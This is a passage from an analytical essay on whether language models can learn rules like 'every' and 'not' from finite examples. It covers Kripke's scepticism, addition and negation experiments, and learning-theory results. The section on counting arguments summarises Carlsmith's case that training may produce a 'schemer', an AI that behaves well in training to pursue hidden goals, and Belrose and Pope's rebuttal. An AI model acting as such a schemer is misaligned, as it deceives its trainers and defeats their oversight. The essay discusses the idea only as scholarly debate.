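A machine with two states can judge every finite string correctly. It starts in a state that means "all blue so far" and reads one statement at a time. If it reads "not blue", it switches to a state that means "not all blue" and stays there. Its final state gives the answer, however long the string is.

Asher and colleagues accept that a neural network can represent such a rule, since networks can approximate a very wide range of functions arbitrarily closely. They deny that a language model can always learn it, so the disagreement is about which hypotheses a learner prefers. The two-state machine handles strings of any length because it repeats one step. A learner that stores a separate judgement for each string has no basis for judging a longer one. A maximum-entropy prior treats the machine as one more list of judgements and gives it no advantage for being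 simple.

To check their predictions, Asher and colleagues tested several language models that are now old. BERT-large correctly answered "yes" for five short texts in which two things had the same colour, but also answered "yes" for all five in which the colours differed. RoBERTa-large correctly classified all nine texts in which everything had the same colour, but only 4 of 53 texts with an exception, and none of those with five or more objects. In January 2023, ChatGPT was given a description of a shirt with blue bears, snails, guitars, rabbits and stars and fifteen hearts of unstated colour, and answered that everything on it was blue. Asher and colleagues call their ChatGPT results anecdotal.

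They take these errors to support the argument, but the errors are the opposite of the one in the proof of Proposition 3. In that proof, the model fails to recognise a long string in which everything *is* blue, whereas BERT and RoBERTa recognised every uniform text and missed the exceptions. A program that missed exceptions in this way would approve a record of pictures with a mushroom in the middle. BERT also failed with two objects, where infinite domains are not at issue.

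### Kripke's argument applied to language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, connect the theorem with Kripke. A model's training data correspond to the sums the woman had done, and its record may fit both plus and quus. Testing the model on new cases doesn't remove the problem, because the test is finite too. Barman and colleagues conclude that good scores on a benchmark, even one designed to differ from the training data, do not establish that a model has learned a rule.

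Barman and colleagues consider several replies. A defender of dispositions can point out that training fixes the model's probabilities even for texts that were not in its training data. They ask in response how anyone knows that the model is therefore disposed to add rather than "quadd", and what justifies assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. These are reasonable questions for a developer, but they are closer to Hume's question than to Kripke's, because the model may have a definite disposition even if nobody knows which one it is.

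Another reply is that one could build in an inductive bias towards the right rule. Barman and colleagues ask where one would put it. They grant that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure. But a network that someone could program to add numbers may still be unable to learn addition from examples.

Identification in the limit, which Barman and colleagues call learning in the limit, also seems to offer a way out, because a learner that proceeds like the bold ornithologist needs to change its mind about a universal claim at most once. Barman and colleagues answer that this assumes the words keep the same meaning as the domain grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. They then restate the 2023 theorem with an explicit condition, a "Kripkean justification pattern", under which the training data make all outcomes outside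 the training range about equally probable. Under that condition, they say, one change of mind is not enough. Stating the condition makes the theorem easier to assess, because it shows that the theorem rules out induction beyond the training range by assumption.

The appendix with this argument also contains a mistake, or at least a confusing use of terms. Its Proposition 1 equates learning in the limit with a condition that mathematicians normally use for questions a procedure can settle without ever revising its answer. This conflicts with the appendix's remark about universal claims.

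The last reply is Kripke's own appeal to shared practice. Barman and colleagues accept that a community's corrections can hold a speaker to a rule, but a model under test faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. They add that shared practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't explain what enables anyone to produce them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also draws on Kripke to argue that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following it requires a practice in which others can evaluate and correct the performance. A benchmark lacks such a practice, but this is less clearly true of a program in daily use, whose users complain about unwanted mushrooms and whose developers can retrain it.

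### Adding numbers longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues trained six models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, to add whole numbers. Each model trained on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a certain length and then had to add longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The results below are for three of the models.

| Model and longest numbers in training | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
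|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | plain text | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | digit columns | 99.30% | 59.27% | 1.47% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | plain text | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | added number features | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Abacus positions | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | plain text | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
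| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | added number features | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

Occasional slips can't explain the drop for the plain-text models. Qwen3-0.6B got none of the slightly longer sums right, but it should have got more than half of them right if it made mistakes at the same rate per digit as at the trained lengths.

The other methods supply structure that the plain sums lack. With "digit columns", the model receives the digits of each number by column and produces its answer from the units upwards. With "added number features", the model reads ordinary text together with a numerical description of each number, and gets extra training on properties such as carrying. The Abacus method marks each digit's column, so that units line up with units and tens with tens, but gives no instructions for carrying. Barman and colleagues regard its 34.20 per cent as a positive result and attribute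 it mainly to the inductive bias.

Having the right information in its internal state was not enough for Llama-3.2-1B to add longer numbers reliably. After plain training, a simple probe could read the last digit of the sum from that state in only 12.7 per cent of cases, little better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. With the added number features, the probe could read it in 84.8 per cent of cases, but the model still got only 0.10 per cent of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training.

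The experiments closest to the theorem test "every" directly. Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and in some prompts told it to scan from left to right and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. The hint helped with short and moderately long sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. They also trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers and tested them on sequences of up to 100. Some learned to write down the verdict so far, the next number and the new verdict, which are the steps of the two-state machine. These stayed accurate on longer sequences than transformers trained only on the answers, but their accuracy also eventually collapsed.

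Other researchers have had more success with longer inputs. Barman and colleagues point out that their addition tests combine two difficulties, representing longer numbers and applying the procedure to them. A failure may come from unfamiliar positions in the text rather than from a quus-like rule, and the improvement with Abacus positions fits that explanation.

### Formulas for word problems

Barman and colleagues also tested whether models can form a general rule from a single case and apply it. They took 214 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and paired each with a new problem of the same structure. In one source problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. With these quantities labelled *a* to *d*, the model should write the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. It must then apply its formula to a laboratory that makes 347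 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. The right answer is $3,485.

Ten openly available models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters took this test. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the new problems directly, with 91.6 and 90.2 per cent correct. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. Ordinary questions alone would not have revealed this large difference in how well the two models could form and use a formula.

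The scores fell further when the largest number in a problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B dropped from 86.9 to 43.5 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent. OLMo-2-32B got none right, although it wrote about 78 per cent of the formulas correctly. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas and applied 181 of them correctly with the original quantities, but only 90 with the large numbers.

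These figures are better evidence of trouble with long arithmetic than with generality. The models usually found the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, which covers numbers of every size. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse on the large numbers when it solved the problems directly, getting 36.4 per cent correct. The models had no calculator, and the Qwen models ran with their extended reasoning switched off. None of the ten models is among the strongest of 2026.

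Another test gave models an explicit procedure for addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. Asked for 55900 + 40560, it wrote a 0 for each new digit of the answer, so its last recorded step implied 100000, but it then gave the correct total of 96460. At 35 digits, it got 39 per cent of the sums right with the procedure and 26 per cent when asked for the answer alone. The procedure therefore helped the model even though the model did not follow it reliably, which no one could have told from the answers alone.

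*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) presents evidence on the other side, describing language models that followed the rules of invented languages. It argues that they can't simply have memorised the answers. To support this, the researchers searched the web and eight collections of training text for key phrases from their tasks. One rule consisted of about 17 instructions, and they found a match for one of them. This success is finite too, so it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, but it counts against the idea that models can only repeat patterns from their training text.

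### Whether the failures support the theorem

The collapse on longer inputs is consistent with the 2023 theorem but gives it little support. The theorem implies that each model fails at some length, but not which length. A perfect score at 22 digits would fit the theorem as well as a failure does, because the model might still fail at 23 digits or at a million. Each failure confirms that a particular model has a limit, but a network that was too small, or that had trouble with unfamiliar positions, would have a limit even if the theorem's assumptions were false.

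Some of the results count against those assumptions. If training made all answers outside the trained lengths equally probable, Qwen3-0.6B would be guessing when it added numbers of 23 or 24 digits, and would be right less than once in 10^22 attempts. With Abacus positions, it was right 34.20 per cent of the time. Its training set was still finite, so finite training can favour the right extension over the others, at least for a few digits beyond the trained lengths.

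Barman and colleagues write that even stronger biases, training on intermediate steps or the use of tools might extend performance further. They say this would be consistent with their argument because such methods add structure beyond finite use. Their philosophical claim is therefore compatible with both success and failure, so these experiments can't test it. The experiments do support their practical advice, because they show that a good score may reveal little about cases outside the tested range. One model scored 98.60 per cent on sums of up to 30 digits but 13.60 per cent on slightly longer ones.

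The theorem no longer applies in its original form if added structure is allowed. Asher and colleagues call their assumptions about learning mild, but acknowledge that they don't know whether their claims hold under different ones. They also say they have not examined learners with a restricted set of hypotheses about what words like "every" mean, although they recommend building knowledge of language into models to restrict the hypotheses in this way.

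## The reply from learning theory that examples suffice when the possible rules are limited

Asher and colleagues leave open what happens when a learner can consider only some meanings of "every". Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples, assumes limits of this kind. Learning theorists reply to the sceptic that examples can fix a rule when the learner chooses from a limited set of possible rules, called a hypothesis class, and that sometimes very few examples are enough. They concede that examples never fix a rule without such a limit.

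### Three pictures out of sixteen

There were 65,536 possible rules for the sixteen pictures with or without a cap, stem, gills and spots, and ten labels left 64 of them. Suppose the learner can consider only bans that forbid every picture with all the features on some list. Each of the four features is either on the list or off it, so there are 2^4 = 16 such bans. The mushroom ban lists the cap and the stem. A ban that lists all four features forbids one picture, and a ban that lists none forbids all sixteen.

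Three labelled pictures then leave only the mushroom ban:

| Picture | Label | What the learner can infer | Bans left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap and stem only | forbidden | gills and spots are not on the list | 4 |
| Everything but the cap | permitted | the cap is on the list | 2 |
| Everything but the stem | permitted | the stem is on the list | 1 |

The learner never considers the rule "no cap with a stem, unless there are spots", because these bans can't mention the absence of a feature. This limit excludes 65,520 rules before the teacher labels anything, and the three labels exclude 15 of the remaining 16. The teacher's original ten labels would also have been enough for this learner.

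Learning theorists call a set of examples that fits only one rule in the class a teaching set. Its size depends on the rule and the class. A ban with two listed features needs one forbidden picture, which has those features and no others, and two permitted pictures, each lacking a different one of the two. If the class contains all 65,536 rules, every rule's teaching set must include all sixteen pictures.

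With 30 features instead of four, there are 2^30 bans of this form, just over a billion, and as many pictures. Three well-chosen pictures are still enough to teach the mushroom ban. But the teacher has to know which bans the learner can consider, and both have to describe pictures using the same features.

### What random examples guarantee

Developers rarely choose training examples this carefully. They usually collect them from a source such as the web and hope that they are representative. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the standard now called "probably approximately correct", which requires an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

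The number of examples needed follows from a short argument. Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule gives the right label to a random picture with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits *n* independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^*n*, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). If the class *H* contains |*H*| rules, the probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*n*). This is no more than δ if

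*n* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A learner with that many examples can choose any rule that fits them. For the 2^30 bans, an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence takes (20.8 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 2,540 examples. A 31st feature doubles the number of bans but adds only about 69 examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of the class size. If the learner had to consider every possible rule for pictures with 30 features, the formula would require 74 billion examples, about 69 times as many as there are pictures.

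The formula covers every possible source of pictures, so it can overestimate how many examples a particular source requires. If each feature appears in half the pictures, independently of the others, a learner can list the features that all the forbidden pictures share. With twelve forbidden pictures, the learner has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding the exact ban, and collecting twelve takes about 48 random pictures on average.

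The guarantee holds only if the right rule is in the class, the examples are independent draws, and later pictures come from the same source. Even then, it limits only the average error. Suppose that one picture in 10,000 has both a cap and a stem. A rule that bans only pictures with all 30 features then has an error of at most 0.01 per cent, far better than required, but it lets through nearly every mushroom. A learner could easily end up with this rule, since 2,540 random pictures have about a 78 per cent chance of containing no mushroom. Reducing ε to 0.001 per cent would take 2.54 million examples, and the learned rule could still let through a tenth of the mushrooms.

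### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. M. Gold asked when a learner with unlimited time and examples can find exactly the right rule, a standard known as identification in the limit. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) restates his result for learners that receive both permitted and forbidden examples. The learner works through a list of all the rules in its class and always adopts the first one that fits every example so far. Only finitely many rules come before the right one, and each of them mislabels some case. When that case turns up, the learner drops the rule for good, so it eventually reaches the right rule and keeps it.

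This works even for infinite classes, provided that a computer can list the rules and apply each one to any case. An example is the class containing "no mushrooms" and every rule R(*k*), which forbids mushrooms in the first *k* pictures and permits anything afterwards. Suppose "no mushrooms" is the right rule. If it comes first on the list, the learner is right from the start. If it comes right after R(0) to R(999), the learner reaches it once the teacher has labelled a mushroom after picture 999 as forbidden. Infinitely many other R(*k*) still fit the labels, but they no longer affect what the learner does.

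The class of rules must still be limited in some way, because if there are infinitely many pictures, no list can contain every way of labelling them. The theorem also doesn't limit how long learning may take. Chen and colleagues point out that a learner might succeed only after seeing examples too long to use in practice, and until then it would seem unable to learn the rule at all.

Gold also considered learners that receive only examples of what a language contains, much as a child hears mostly grammatical sentences. He showed that such learners cannot learn some classes of languages. Suppose the class includes every finite set of permitted pictures and one infinite set. A hostile teacher can show one picture from the infinite set repeatedly until the learner guesses that only this picture is permitted. She then adds a second picture from that set and alternates the two until the learner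 guesses exactly those two, then adds a third, and so on. If the learner never guesses the set being shown at some stage, it has failed to learn that finite set. If it guesses every set correctly, it keeps changing its guess forever and never settles on the infinite set that the teacher is listing.

If a learner guesses the infinite set early and that guess is too large, then in Gold's words, "the sample will never tell you you're wrong". Similarly, a program given only permitted pictures never receives a label that contradicts the rule "everything is permitted".

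### When missing examples count as evidence

In *Identification of Probabilities*, Vitányi and Chater (2017) observe that negative results like Gold's often depend on samples designed to mislead the learner. They assume that the examples are independent random draws from a fixed distribution, one that a computer with a source of randomness could reproduce. With some restrictions, they describe an algorithm that identifies the distribution exactly, with probability 1, after a finite number of examples, though nobody knows in advance how many it will need.

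The algorithm can succeed where Gold's learner failed because it can use missing examples as evidence. Vitányi and Chater mention a child who thinks that "dog" applies to every animal. Hearing more dogs called "dog" never refutes this, but the child can notice that people don't use the word for cats. The same applies to pictures. Suppose a source would include a mushroom in one picture out of 100 when mushrooms are allowed. The probability of 1,000 pictures without one would then be about 0.00004, so a learner that sees such a run has good reason to think that mushrooms are being excluded.

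Other assumptions about the source lead to similar results. Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, argues that nearly all the classes of language that interest linguists are identifiable in the limit with probability 1 if the sentences come from an ergodic random process, roughly one in which the frequencies in a single long sample approach the true probabilities. Vitányi and Chater also consider sequences in which each item may depend on earlier ones. In that case, the learner can settle on a process for which the whole sequence is typical, but there may be several such processes.

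These results weaken the claim that permitted examples can never teach an exclusion. But the learner identifies which pictures the source produces, and a prohibition is only one possible reason that some never appear. An illustrator who dislikes drawing mushrooms could produce the same distribution of pictures as one who was told not to draw them.

### How long the training examples have to be

Gold's theorem guarantees that a learner eventually succeeds, and several researchers have tried to find out when. Chen and colleagues study rules for strings of symbols and ask how long the labelled strings must be before a learner can correctly label strings of every length. Their learner chooses the simplest rule that fits the examples. They prove that no other learner can, in general, succeed with shorter strings if "simplest" means the same thing for both.

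A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. If the right machine has *c* states, labels for all strings of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols are enough to distinguish its rule from that of any other machine with at most *c* states, because two such machines with different rules always label at least one of those strings differently.

The machine that checks whether every object is blue has two states, so the seven strings of up to two objects, including the empty string, are enough examples. A learner that prefers machines with fewer states can use these strings, once labelled, to learn to judge "every object is blue" correctly for strings of any length. Asher and colleagues, however, claim that no finite text can teach a language model the word "every".

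However, those seven labels don't establish that the learner has found the right rule. The rule "the first ten objects are blue" agrees with all seven and needs a machine with 12 states. If that were the right rule, the learner would keep the two-state machine until it received a label for a string of ten blue objects followed by a non-blue one. To exclude every wrong machine with up to 12 states, a teacher can label all 8,388,607 strings of up to 22 objects. These labels are enough only if she knows from another source that the right machine has no more than 12 states.

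Context-free grammars can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. A learner can identify them in the limit, and for grammars of any given size, examples up to some length are sufficient. But Chen and colleagues prove that no computer program can calculate a sufficient length from the size. With such a program, one could decide whether two grammars produce the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length, and mathematicians have proved that no program can decide this in general.

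Transformers fall somewhere between these two. Chen and colleagues use a programming language called C-RASP, which can express everything that certain idealised transformers can. For simple programs with one layer, a sufficient example length grows at most with the square of the precision of the numbers in the program. For programs with two layers, it grows as a power of the precision, with an exponent that depends on the number of attention heads, the parts of the network that select which parts of the input to use. These results assume unlimited computing power and a learner that finds the simplest program, whereas developers train networks by repeated small adjustments.

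In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) compare two idealised transformers that can read inputs of any length. One can be the trained network and the other a network that follows the right rule. If the two nearly agree on every input up to a certain length *N*, they nearly agree on all longer inputs. For each long input, the proof constructs a short one that each network treats in almost the same way as the long one.

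Izzo and colleagues also limit the class of possible rules. The network's position markings must repeat after a fixed number of places, and its special treatment of nearby symbols can reach back only a fixed distance. They explain that without these limits, determining the network's rule would require arbitrarily long inputs. For example, a network that marked every position differently could change its behaviour at position 10,001, and no shorter input would reveal the change.

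*N* can also be very large. For networks with one layer, the formula for *N* contains the term 2^(*p*/γ), where *p* is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between the scores that determine which symbols the network attends to. With 16 bits and a gap of 1, the term is 65,536, but with a gap of one half it is more than 4 billion. The formula gives a sufficient length, but a much shorter one may be enough. Even so, nobody could check agreement on every input of 65,536 symbols, so the theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give developers a test they could run.

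### Whether language models use the limit

A learner may have enough examples to determine a rule and still fail to find it. Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, tested for this failure with rules that change strings of letters. One rule replaces *b* with *a* whenever the *b* comes directly after *ba*. Whether a letter changes depends on a window of two to five letters, taken from the original string for some rules and from the output for others.

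The samples determined each rule because they included what learning theorists call a characteristic sample, from which a known algorithm can quickly reconstruct the rule for strings of every length. For the rule about *ba*, the characteristic sample consists of all 15 strings of up to three letters, and the rule changes only *bab*, which becomes *baa*. The prompt also gave the model the hypothesis class (the set of possible rules) by stating the type of rule, the size of the window and the alphabet.

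The models had to write a minimal set of replacements. The table shows how often these sets reproduced every example in the prompt when the alphabet had four letters, the rule had three replacements and the window covered the original string. Each figure is based on ten rules.

| Model | Window of 2 | Window of 3 | Window of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 0% |
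| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 90% | 80% | 10% |

When Hua and colleagues increased the sample to four or five times the minimum, the average score fell almost to zero. Repeating the same examples to make the prompt equally long lowered it much less. Extra examples would not hurt a learner that kept to the stated class, because any rule in the class that fits the characteristic sample also fits every other example.

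All six models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. But describing the class of rules in a prompt does not change which rules a model can represent or which it tends to infer. An ordinary program with the class built in would have solved every task, so the examples were sufficient and the failures came from the models.

### The sceptic's answer

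A sceptic can accept all of these theorems and ask what justifies the limit. The three labelled pictures give no reason to ignore exceptions for spots, since the learner ruled them out before seeing any pictures. Kripke's sceptic would add that "forbid whatever has all of these features" is itself a rule, which somebody could interpret in a quus-like way. Learning theory cannot answer this objection, because it assumes that the rules in the class already have definite meanings.

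Someone who only wants to know what a program will do can set aside his question about meaning. The program does not have to understand the limit, because if it cannot represent an exception for spots, it will never follow one, whatever anybody means by the instruction. But nobody can say that a large neural network is unable to represent such an exception.

The class of rules a network can represent is finite, but too large for that limit to be useful. A network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each can be in at most 2^16,000,000,000 states. By the formula for random examples, it would need about 1.1 trillion examples for an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The class also includes rules that fit the training data and fail everywhere else. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom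 Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for getting cases outside the training set wrong. The networks labelled nearly all the training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. An ordinarily trained network scored 98.5 per cent on new cases, although its adjustable numbers were close to those of networks that failed.

Since the architecture permitted both outcomes, the good result must have come from how training chooses among the rules that fit. Such a preference can substitute for a strict limit on the possible rules. Suppose we give every rule a weight before seeing any examples, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then ln(1/*w*) can replace ln |*H*| in the formula, where *w* is the weight of the rule the learner chooses. A rule with a weight of one in a million needs about 1,840 examples for the same guarantee, even if the class is infinite.

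There is evidence that networks have such preferences. Untrained GPT-2 networks favoured simple sequences in the 2023 experiment that counted against equal starting weights. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually do better on new cases than narrow ones. They also cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different. These results show that networks do not pick at random from the rules that fit, but they don't provide a weight for "no mushrooms" in any particular network.

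### Whether "many rules fit" is an argument

Users of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, have disagreed about how much it matters that many rules fit the same examples. A 2022 post, *A philosopher’s critique of RLHF*, concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system on people's ratings of its behaviour. One commenter argued that even if the system learns a policy, or rule for behaving, that works well in every situation its trainers can devise, "there are still near infinite such policies", which differ in the situations the trainers did not try. The commenter concluded that the system is unlikely to have learned the right one.

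This conclusion requires a premise about the learner's inductive bias as well as the number of rules that fit. Of the 64 rules that fit the ten labels, one is right. If all are equally likely, the learner has a 1 in 64 chance of finding it. If the learner's preferences make the right rule 100 times as likely as each of the others, the chance is 100 in 163, or about 61 per cent.

Belrose and Pope make this point by parodying an argument by Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk. Carlsmith argues that training may well produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well in training to serve hidden goals. Many different goals would lead a schemer to behave well, whereas an honest system needs fairly specific ones, so "more" schemers than honest systems would pass. Belrose and Pope reply that by the same reasoning no network should ever generalise. In one experiment they cite, a network trained on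 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers generalised to new sums. Yet the number of functions that fit those 992 sums has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other sums.

They blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favours any of them. The results depend on how the possibilities are divided. Dividing them into "right rule" and "wrong rule" gives the right rule a probability of 1/2, while counting each of the 64 rules separately gives it 1/64. Carnap had run into the same problem when he compared ways of weighting descriptions of a world.

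A defender of the counting argument can reply that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of the network's internal numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and many different settings compute the same function. If functions that generalise take up a large share of the settings, the network's success with addition is expected. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it can no longer rely only on the claim that many rules fit the examples. They also have to show how large a share of the settings compute harmful functions, and nobody knows how to measure this for a large network.

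The success with addition doesn't show that the preferred rule will be the intended one either. A network may favour simple functions, but not necessarily those that a person would call simple. Belrose and Pope add that "simple" only means "likely" if a simple rule is defined as one with a short description in a language that gives likely rules short descriptions. They infer too quickly from the commercial success of neural networks that these networks generalise as people want, since an image generator could sell very well even if it drew a forbidden mushroom in one of every 10,000 pictures.

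L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, raised a further problem in the question that prompted the 2022 post. She had heard a talk about people who trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing videos of its attempts, and she objected that those people already knew what a backflip was. She thought the harder problem was an entirely new kind of event, such as the arrival of the internet, for which nobody has a category yet. In the terms of learning theory, her worry is that the right rule may not be in the class at all, which is different from being unsure which rule in the class is right. If the right rule is missing, neither the teaching set nor the formula for random examples guarantees anything.

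Belrose and Pope also discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, and where it lives, small black dots are usually flies, so its behaviour fits "snap at flies" and "snap at small black dots" equally well. Fodor saw no way for natural selection to favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that it doesn't have to, because the frog only needs to behave properly in the situations it is likely to meet. That is a good answer for a frog that can survive missing a few flies. But someone who has told a program never to generate a mushroom also cares about unlikely situations, and a rule that differs from the right one only in those situations may already have passed every test.

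## The reply that the meaning comes from the words and not from examples of obedience

People rarely learn a ban from pictures marked as permitted or forbidden, though the sceptics and the learning theorists both ask how a learner could do so. Someone who knows the words "don't", "generate" and "mushroom" understands "don't generate a mushroom" the first time she hears it, even if she has never seen anyone obey or break it. If she learned a minute ago that a morel is a fungus with a honeycombed cap, she understands "don't generate a morel" too.

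Philosophers and linguists explain how people understand instructions they have never seen obeyed by compositionality, the principle that the meanings of a phrase's parts and the way they are arranged determine what the phrase means. A speaker who knows 10,000 nouns and 100 verbs, and can put "don't" in front, can form two million instructions. She can't have seen people obey more than a few of them, yet she understands them all. On this view, permitted and forbidden examples can illustrate an instruction or test whether someone has understood it, but its meaning comes from the words.

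### How much of the problem comes back

A person who understands the instruction learned its words from finitely many uses. Kripke's sceptic can suggest that by "not" she means *quot*, which reverses any statement made before next Friday and leaves later ones unchanged. Everything she has said and heard so far fits both readings, and defining "not" in other words only raises the same question about those words. Logically, the sceptic's argument is as strong for words as it is for instructions.

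The learner still gains a good deal, because every use of a word is evidence of what it means. The ten labels for the sixteen pictures were also consistent with the rule "no cap with a stem, unless there are spots". A learner who builds the ban from its words can make this mistake only if she doesn't count spotted mushrooms as mushrooms or fails to apply "not" to them. If she misunderstands "mushroom", she will also leave out spotted toadstools when someone asks her to draw mushrooms, and deny that a fly agaric is a mushroom. Menus, field guides and ordinary requests can therefore correct her understanding of the ban even if they never mention it.

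Restricting the possible meanings helps even more with "not". In an instruction, "not" turns the set of pictures a noun applies to into a set of forbidden pictures. Sixteen pictures form 65,536 sets, so there are 65,536^65,536 ways to assign a forbidden set to each set, and no list of examples could eliminate all but one. But if the learner considers only operations that take one picture at a time and depend only on whether the noun applies to it, there are four: forbid the pictures the noun applies to, forbid the others, forbid everything, or forbid nothing. One forbidden mushroom and one permitted traffic cone leave only the first, which the learner can apply to every noun she knows or later learns.

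This argument applies the learning theorists' reply to a word, and it needs the same kind of limit on what the learner considers. Whether a program benefits depends on whether it treats "not" as a single operation on whatever follows or as one more word with its own associations.

### How language models process "not"

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for such an operation inside language models. They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, giving 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. For example, one prompt might begin "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the other "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair had two candidate answers, one right for each prompt, and the researchers checked which answer the model gave the higher probability.

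| Model | Right without "not" | Right with "not" | Right with "not", some later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The scores are near 50 per cent, as guessing would produce, but a model that ignored "not" would score far lower. It would rank the same answer higher with or without the negation, so Llama-3.1 would be right on only about 5 per cent of the negated prompts. Adding the negation shifted the probabilities towards the right answer in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs, though often by too little to make that answer the more probable one.

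Zhou and colleagues trace many of the errors to attention in the middle and later layers, which promotes words that usually go with the topic. This can produce completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". When they disabled attention from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 per cent. These figures are for the layer that worked best for each model on the same questions, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat.

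Zhou and colleagues also compared two accounts of how a model arrives at a right answer. It might collect candidates and suppress those that fit the negated word, or it might build a representation of the whole phrase, such as "not gas", and promote words that fit it. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did both. Early layers carry information about "not" to the position of the negated word, and middle layers carry the combination to the end of the prompt, where "not gas" promoted "solid" and "not in Asia" promoted "America". They used a separate language model to label the results and found promoted words of this kind in more than 80 per cent of examples, and suppressed words related to the negated phrase in more than 30 per cent.

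These models combine "not" with the phrase after it, as the compositional view requires. But "America" is only one place that is not in Asia, and the full meaning also covers Africa, Europe and the Moon. A likely alternative is enough to fill a blank and may help a program find something to draw instead of a mushroom, but it doesn't divide all possible pictures into permitted and forbidden ones.

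Other studies suggest that models apply what they have learned about negation unevenly. García-Ferrero, Altuna and Alvez (2023) found in *This is not a Dataset* that models fine-tuned on negative sentences performed better but still generalised poorly. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo and Moon, 2025), models often gave logically inconsistent judgements when they had to detect false content in negated text.

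Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, found that it matters which negative expressions a model is trained on. The choice should have mattered little if "not", "no longer" and the "un-" of "unable" all relied on the same operation. Tan and Blanco collected more than 1.8 million samples from Wikipedia covering 214 negative expressions, and trained models to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. They then tested BERT-large on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation.

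| Extra training for BERT-large | Questions right | Groups of related questions all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.2% |
| Affixes, as in "unable" | 50.1% | 6.7% |
| Single words, as in "not" | 48.3% | 3.7% |
| Several words, as in "no longer" | 48.9% | 4.6% |

Affixes helped most, with a relative gain of 7.1 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for single words. Variety may partly explain this, since the training set had 167 different negative words with affixes but only 36 single words, and "not" alone made up 42 per cent of the single-word cases. The training task also teaches a model when writers use negation rather than how negation changes a sentence's meaning. Even the best version answered only half the questions correctly and rarely got every question in a group right, so it had not learned to handle "not" reliably. BERT-large is also an old and small model, and the largest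 model in the study had only 3 billion parameters.

### Adding "not" as an operation

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that a language model can't get "not" right while it treats it as one more word. Both had worked on the proof about "every" a year earlier. Their starting point is that reasonable degrees of belief satisfy

P(not *A*) = 1 − P(*A*),

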